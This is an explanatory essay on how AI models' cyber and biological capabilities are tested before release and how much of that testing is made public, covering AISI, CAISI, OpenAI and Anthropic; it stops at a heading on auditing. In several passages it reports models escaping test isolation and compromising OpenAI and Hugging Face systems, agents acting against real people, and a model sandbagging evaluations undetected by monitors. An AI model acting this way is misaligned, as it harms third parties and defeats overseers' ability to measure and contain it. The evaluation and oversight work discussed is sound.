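# Public and confidential testing of AI models' capabilities before release

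## Which parts of an evaluation can be public and which secret

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding a flaw in a web browser or working out why a laboratory experiment failed. A safeguard evaluation tests the refusals and filters meant to keep customers from using the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's tests of a new model, reports results of both kinds. In a safeguard test, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that attackers write to get round refusals. In capability tests, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

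A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to customers or the public, while the findings can still delay the release or change its terms. The developer tests its own model and describes the tests and results in a published document called a system card. Independent organisations, such as the security company Irregular, test models by arrangement with the developer. Governments also have testing bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

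Testing any dangerous capability raises the question of how much of the work to publish, but computer security raises it most sharply, because the skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker find and use it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that as models improve, they can strengthen defences and also speed up attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that during testing, Astra found a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit for it, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. A criminal with the same exploit could break into any vulnerable server within reach. Irregular is disclosing the flaws Astra found to the parties concerned.

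So a cyber test can produce a working weapon as well as a score. Most biological tests of models are further from producing one. In those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model answers questions about laboratory work or predicts measurements, such as the effect of mutations on a well-studied human protein.

### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

The tester chooses tasks, obtains a version of the model, draws out its capabilities, scores the runs and compares the score with a threshold. Then somebody decides whether to release the model, and somebody writes a report. OpenAI followed all these steps with Astra in the summer of 2026.

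Security testers use two standard kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A program can check the string, so scoring is easy and leaves little room for dispute, but each task tests only a narrow skill. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a model can attempt a multi-step attack, in principle without harming anyone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a real network in some ways, since it has no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

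AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) is about one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

OpenAI's own evaluation of Astra combined public and private benchmarks with sessions led by human experts. One benchmark was ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and asks for a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test tasks or answers and inflates its score. It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better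 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on these tasks, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

A model's score depends partly on which version is tested. If the model refuses a task and the refusal is scored as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biological tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is presumably between the two, and evaluators can find it by testing a safeguards-off version, a copy of the model without the refusals and filters that customers meet. Developers often call a copy without the trained refusals "helpful-only". AISI's *Incident Report* explains that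 AISI runs its cyber tests with developers' cyber filters switched off to see the most a model can do, and that the public cannot buy the models in that configuration.

Testers also differ in how much access they have to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box testers can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box testers have somewhat more access, for instance to the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. White-box testers can also inspect the internals, such as the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and can retrain the model in ways of their own design. A tester may have a copy of the model with its safeguards turned off and still be unable to see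 its internals.

Elicitation is the tester's effort to get a model to show its full ability. It includes the prompts, the software tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Testers usually state the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to measure the budget's effect. They allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. On the security tasks and several others, scores kept rising well past the budgets testers normally allow, and newer models gained the most. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of budget.

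Testers sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over several years. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the best models can do. Without the cap, however, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete.

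Scoring is mostly mechanical, but the tester still has to choose how to count repeated attempts. A model may finish a task on some tries and fail on others. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. When Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. The average is the better measure of how reliable the model is, while nine out of ten is closer to what an attacker could achieve by trying until something works.

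The tester then compares the findings with a threshold, the level of measured capability at which a rule or precaution begins to apply. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability, if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when a person supplies only the goal. Neither condition contains a number, so no benchmark score could determine whether a model meets it. OpenAI based its conclusion that Astra was Critical partly on the expert-led sessions, in which the model broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

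Other thresholds are numerical. For a set of 322 virology questions, OpenAI used a threshold of 31%. It estimated from the results of 36 human experts that a virologist better than four-fifths of their peers would reach this score. Astra scored 56%.

Each developer's rules determine what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at the "High" level can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process led OpenAI to release Astra on 3 September 2026 with its most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI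 published the system card the same day.

### Six things to disclose or withhold

Six parts of an evaluation can each be made public or kept secret: the model, the tasks, the threshold, the results, the tester's identity and the fact that a test took place. Keeping the last one secret means keeping the other five secret too. Otherwise, almost any combination is possible, and testers have tried many.

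The identity of the tested model can be public or secret. OpenAI named Astra on 7 August 2026, four weeks before its release, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. CAISI has disclosed less. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased advanced models, but does not name those models.

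Tasks can be public. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, presents an open set of cyber ranges so that other people can run the same attacks on other models. OpenAI and its partners have never published the 60 questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI gives the scientific reason that unpublished questions cannot leak into training data. Testers may also keep a task secret for security, because it might teach an attacker something, and either reason can apply without the other. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, AISI commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks and later adapted public ones, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before release and needed automated tests.

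OpenAI publishes the exact wording of its Critical threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides through a classified process how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The government may examine such a model before selected organisations, called "trusted partners", get early access to it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, makes the arrangement voluntary for developers. The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order does not settle which factors count towards the threshold or how much of the threshold will be public.

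A tester can publish some parts of its results and withhold others. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the Chinese model's success rate on ExploitBench beside those of other models, with error bars. Irregular also published scores for Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But it described the flaws behind those scores only in general terms, because some may still be present in systems people use. A tester can also withhold all of its results from the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models before release but made no provision for public transparency about the testing.

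The tester's identity is commonly kept partly secret, though AISI and Irregular both sign their work. NIST mentions that evaluators "from across government" may take part in CAISI's tests but does not list their agencies. According to OpenAI's system card, an unnamed academic collaborator supplied the data for a test on bat coronaviruses, and 14 unnamed outside experts helped set the thresholds for several of the biological tests. Readers can see that outsiders contributed but cannot judge their qualifications or ask them questions.

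Finally, the fact that a test took place can itself be public or secret. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations discloses this only in part, because it shows that testing happens but not whether any particular model has been tested. AISI has disclosed even a gap in its testing. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the internet in July 2026, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. This section has no example of a wholly secret test because the public would not know about one.

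### Three views of who should test and who should know

The people who argue about these choices mostly hold one of three positions.

Some favour developer-only reporting, in which the company that built the model tests it and decides what to publish. Everyone else relies on the system card and the company's other announcements for information about the tests.

Advocates of open evaluation want testers from outside the company to examine the model and publish their methods and results in enough detail for others to check the work.

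Classified evaluation has been proposed mainly for cyber capability. The government would test the models, and the law would keep the tasks, thresholds or results secret. Officials would then decide which developers, researchers and operators of important systems may learn the findings.

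## The case for developers testing their own models and choosing what to publish

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, the company runs the main tests, decides what the results mean, and chooses how much to publish and when to invite outsiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, provides for independent tests of a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Neither company argues for excluding outsiders altogether. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, calls for stronger public institutions that can run pre-deployment evaluations.

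### What the developer has that outsiders lack

A developer has a version of its model with the safeguards off from the start, and outsiders can use that version only if the developer provides it. OpenAI's framework calls for testing this version with the most capable settings and the best supporting software, and OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on what attackers could get from the model.

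The developer also has the training records, so if it suspects contamination, it can search the training data for the test's answers. An outsider has to guess from the scores whether the model was trained on them.

Developers can also test a model during training, whereas outside testers often get it shortly before release. When OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on 7 August, the tests behind it were only a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A tester who first saw the model in late August could not have prompted that pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An outside organisation probably could not keep up with that schedule unless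 its staff more or less worked inside the company.

The last argument is that developers need to protect commercial and dangerous secrets. Anthropic (2026) says it redacts its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Each additional organisation that holds a copy of a model with its safeguards off also increases the risk that somebody will steal it.

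In-house testing can still be unsafe. In July 2026, during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI, they compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Better access also doesn't guarantee a better test. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy. In a log of changes to that policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason in writing before it answers. The company thought it probably hadn't badly underestimated its models. A defender of developer-only reporting can fairly reply that outsiders know about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily.

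### From a test to a release decision

A safety framework is supposed to settle some of the consequences of a test before anyone sees the result. Under its framework, OpenAI first describes a capability that would make severe harm more likely. For each automated test, it then picks an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that a model may have that capability. Staff run the tests before deployment and compile a Capabilities Report for the internal Safety Advisory Group.

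The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence calls for a "deep dive", such as sessions with human experts or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Once the leadership has acted on the group's advice about a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasoning, but may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety.

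OpenAI's testing of Astra produced a good deal of unwelcome news, and OpenAI published a finding that a company that wanted only to look good would have left out. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that in tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

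But OpenAI also wrote the rules it was following. Under the April 2025 framework, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The revision may well have been sensible, but outsiders cannot predict a company's decision from a rule it is revising while it decides.

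OpenAI has since described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Employees can flag safety incidents for possible disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about what to disclose. This group, which also advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, therefore has a say in which failures the public hears about.

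Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has more detailed rules about withholding information. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, after approval by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The company may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons the policy does not list. It must disclose each redaction, so readers know where material is missing, and it aims to give a brief reason.

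Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outside reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so very strong hacking ability would not by itself trigger the mandatory review.

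### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria are demanding. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies' choices account for much of the shortfall.

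The companies scored lowest on measures that would require them to give up control over the findings. All twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company, described any process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

To replicate a capability test, an outsider would need to know how the company elicited the result. OpenAI's framework scored 90% for explaining its elicitation methods. Anthropic's and Microsoft's scored 75% because they listed methods but gave no quantities, and five companies' frameworks scored zero. To rerun a particular test, someone would also need its prompts, budgets and tasks, which is far more detail than even a good description of methods in a framework provides.

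Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualify their most important commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They suggest that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. That seems right, but the study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company introduced Risk Reports and its current rules on redaction. It also measures promises, and a company may publish more or less than it has promised. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card).

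### When silence counts as bad news

According to an argument from economics, the promises hardly matter because companies will publish anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, in papers about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have tested their models for reliability, and the models scored 90, 60 and 30 respectively. Buyers know the three scores, but not which model got which. They will pay in proportion to the score they expect. A firm can publish its model's score or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

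If none of the three firms publishes its score, buyers value each model at the average, 60. That is below Ash's score of 90, so Ash publishes. Buyers then know that the other two models scored 60 and 30, so they value each at the average, 45. That is below Birch's score of 60, so Birch publishes too. Buyers can then work out that Cedar scored 30, so it makes no difference whether Cedar publishes.

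The same thing happens with any number of firms. Buyers assume that a silent firm has the average score of all the silent firms. As long as those scores differ, the firm with the highest one is above the average and gains by publishing. The silent group shrinks until only the worst firms remain. Economists call this "unravelling". If unravelling happened with AI models, nobody would need a law or an outside tester to learn how good a model was, because a missing result would be as informative as a published one.

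It needs several conditions, however, and AI testing meets them badly.

Outsiders can infer a bad result from a company's silence only if they know which tests it ran. Suppose that three of six firms never run a test, and the other three score 90, 60 and 30. The firms with 90 and 60 publish. The firm with 30 stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the three untested firms, whose models would score 60 on average. They therefore value each silent firm at (60 + 60 + 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5, far above the worst firm's actual score. Anthropic's practice of marking each redaction helps, but it doesn't reveal tests that a company never put in the report. A company can also run a test with several prompts and budgets and publish only the run it likes best, without stating anything false.

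The unravelling argument also assumes that publishing does a firm little harm. If publishing set each of the original three firms back 20 points by revealing something useful to competitors, Ash would still publish and keep 70. Birch would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying quiet with Cedar, so unravelling would stop after one firm. Companies justify redactions by citing trade secrets and public safety, and both are claims that disclosure does harm. The more weight one gives these reasons for secrecy, the less one can rely on the argument that developers will publish voluntarily.

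The results that developers publish also have to be truthful, and outsiders can rarely check a test that a company ran in-house on a model version nobody else has.

### A high cyber score is good news and bad news

Even with all of that in place, unravelling depends on everyone agreeing which scores are good. They agree about reliability but not about cyber capability. A bank looking for flaws in its own software would prefer the model that scored 90, while a regulator worried about criminals would prefer the one that scored 30, or at least ask fewer questions about it.

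Suppose the three scores now measure how well each firm's model can attack computer systems. Ash might hide its 90 for fear of regulators, and Cedar might hide its 30 for fear of losing customers. The silent firms would then average 60, which is what an outsider would have guessed with no information. If every firm were known to fear regulators more than it wanted customers, unravelling would run in the other direction, and the firm with the weakest model would publish first. But outsiders don't know whether a particular firm cares more about regulators or customers, and the balance can change from one release to the next.

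Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was a safety warning that could also help sell the model. OpenAI reported the score in a post explaining why it had delayed the release and would restrict access. By 5 November, OpenAI's news page headed *Safety* listed GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, as a product launch. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing an alarming result four weeks before it released the model. But it was also telling security companies that an unusually capable product was coming, so the announcement is weak evidence of what a developer would do if its customers had no use for hacking skill.

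A high benchmark score attracts customers, but a finding that the model has reached the Critical threshold brings delays and restrictions. A company would like the score without the finding, and it controls both when only developers report results.

### Reputation and the law

Defenders reply that a company can't simply make things up, because customers, outside researchers and rivals start testing a model on the day of its release and would soon expose a system card that badly understated its abilities. Many employees who know the truth would also have to keep quiet about a false report. Under its policy, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, takes anonymous complaints about breaches, and may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

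Developers also face legal penalties. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state is willing to go to court. EconoTimes also reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, but that case concerns the agents' actions, not a false report of test results.

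This is a decent answer to the worry about lying, but it does much less about omission. Customers can discover that a published score is wrong, but they are unlikely to discover a test that the company never mentioned. Liability may even make omissions worse. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal claims, so companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague. Unravelling was supposed to push companies to disclose what they would otherwise leave out, but it mostly can't do that for cyber capability.

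OpenAI no longer relies on its reputation alone. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it announced that four outside organisations will work on its premises: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols for this work also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish.

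## The case for publishing evaluations by testers outside the company

The four organisations now assessing OpenAI from the inside work under protocols that cover what they may publish. But supporters of open evaluation want outsiders to choose the tests, run them and publish the results, including those the developer would rather keep private.

A dispute in April 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helps show why published outside evaluations are useful. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and, citing safety, let only about 50 companies use it. Some critics thought the restrictions were overblown or a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. Anthropic was badly placed to settle the dispute,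 because calling a product too dangerous to sell widely also advertises it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments thought they needed independent verification. AISI, which had been running the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, got early access to Mythos.

An outside tester doesn't lose sales when a model scores badly, or have to delay a launch when it scores alarmingly well. The tester can also give the same test to several companies' models, so people can compare the scores. If it publishes its methods, others can catch its mistakes. And if it publishes promptly, people who run vulnerable networks get some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

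*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside testers are less exposed to two problems that can arise inside a company. Colleagues who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts, and safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a launch date. There is also some evidence that outside testing helps. The researchers report that pre-deployment tests by AISI and CAISI found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

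### Private testers and government testers

Some outside testers are private organisations. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. XBOW, an offensive security company, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But XBOW rated it only "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe. XBOW also found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money. That result partly supports LeCun's complaint, and Anthropic had little reason to look for it.

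AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so they don't need fees from developers and can call on colleagues in the security services. But their political superiors can tell them what to publish, as reportedly happened to CAISI in 2026. METR is harder for a government to silence, but it has no official standing, and a developer can decline to work with it.

### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. Each model had five runs at these tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run.

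AISI also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step range. It was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both models had ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

This settled part of the dispute by showing that Mythos Preview was ahead of the other models AISI had tested, though AISI described it as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. The result is weaker evidence about LeCun's suggestion that someone could get similar results from cheaper models, because AISI didn't try to build the best possible attacker out of them.

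AISI was careful about what it concluded from the tests. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computer systems and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such equipment. Because the ranges lacked active defenders, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. It couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended network. It also hadn't found the limit of the model's ability, since performance was still rising when the 100 million tokens ran out.

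In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so within weeks OpenAI had matched the April result for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had improved on it without announcing a new model.

Because AISI published the number of attempts, anyone can check how strong this evidence is. Completions of The Last Ones rose from 3 to 6, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing the range would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had finished that range before.

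In the same post, AISI estimates how quickly models are improving on its narrower set of security tasks. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

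AISI also set out the weaknesses of its estimate. It had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. But the doubling time for the earlier models stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. METR's figures for software tasks, which AISI used as a cross-check, implied 4.2 months. Neither organisation was selling a model, and they got nearly the same answer using different tasks and slightly different sets of models.

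### A harder range and a public warning

AISI's latest published results, from 1 December 2026, deal with part of the April caveat about weakly defended networks. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, the range with no planted way in. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

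AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its Critical threshold. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's claim alone, because AISI had no commercial stake in the score.

The test still had gaps. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, as in its other cyber tests.

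Defenders got their warning on the day the results came out. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed all organisations. The NCSC wanted them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital's IT manager can show the finance director both advice like this and the evidence for it, although attackers can read the same posts.

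But the warning could have come sooner. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI's public evaluations are the best argument for common tests. They covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI didn't need the developers' permission.

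In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

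That December, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another set of cyber tasks, it scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI published in May 2026, is the most useful of the three because DeepSeek had published its own results. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are five of the nine:

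| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | secret | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | seen by a few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture-the-flag) | from a university's training platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |

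V4 nearly keeps up on the first two benchmarks and falls well behind on the other three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times V4's, so if V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

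CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it chose tests to make a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a setup error by CAISI is unlikely to explain V4's poor results on other benchmarks.

That deals with most of the suspicion, but PortBench is CAISI's own test, and outsiders can't see the tasks. Keeping them secret prevents contamination, which may well be why V4 did worse there than on public benchmarks, but readers then have to trust CAISI about a test that the American models won easily. CAISI also had to estimate V4's capture-the-flag score from a subset of the tasks.

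Readers have some grounds for suspicion, because a government can have a stake in the result too. The press release for the first DeepSeek report quoted Howard Lutnick, whose Department of Commerce runs CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates", a quotation no careful tester would want presented with its findings.

But CAISI's results have been more balanced than the press release, and a reader who distrusts Lutnick can read the tables instead. In the 2025 report, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to perform at a similar level. In the 2026 report, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its key findings. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat every American model in the comparison on one mathematics test.

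CAISI has published the most about companies that had no say in its testing, and less about the unreleased American models it tested by agreement with their developers.

### Senator Budd's letter

On 30 June 2026, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let it continue. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, contains the full text of his letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

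Budd's case is mainly about competition with China. He argues that through its work on DeepSeek, CAISI warned American developers and businesses away from unsafe models and showed publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He adds that published findings help later researchers, and that America has many private testers and benchmark builders who would learn from them.

He doesn't object to the National Security Agency's role under the June executive order. He wants the agency and CAISI to work together, and he asks for publication only "to the extent possible". That request leaves open what should happen when a finding about an American model is both useful to researchers and dangerous.

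CAISI did publish on Chinese models that summer. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, and found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but was potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights.

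The Kimi K3 assessment illustrates why a shared test is useful. NIST reported that on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 also finished the range once in ten attempts. Readers could compare these results with AISI's April post and see that Kimi K3 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 had. A company with a weakly defended network could also learn that a model capable of taking over such a network would soon be free to download, and that no provider would be able to cut off an attacker who misused it.

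### A proposal for auditing

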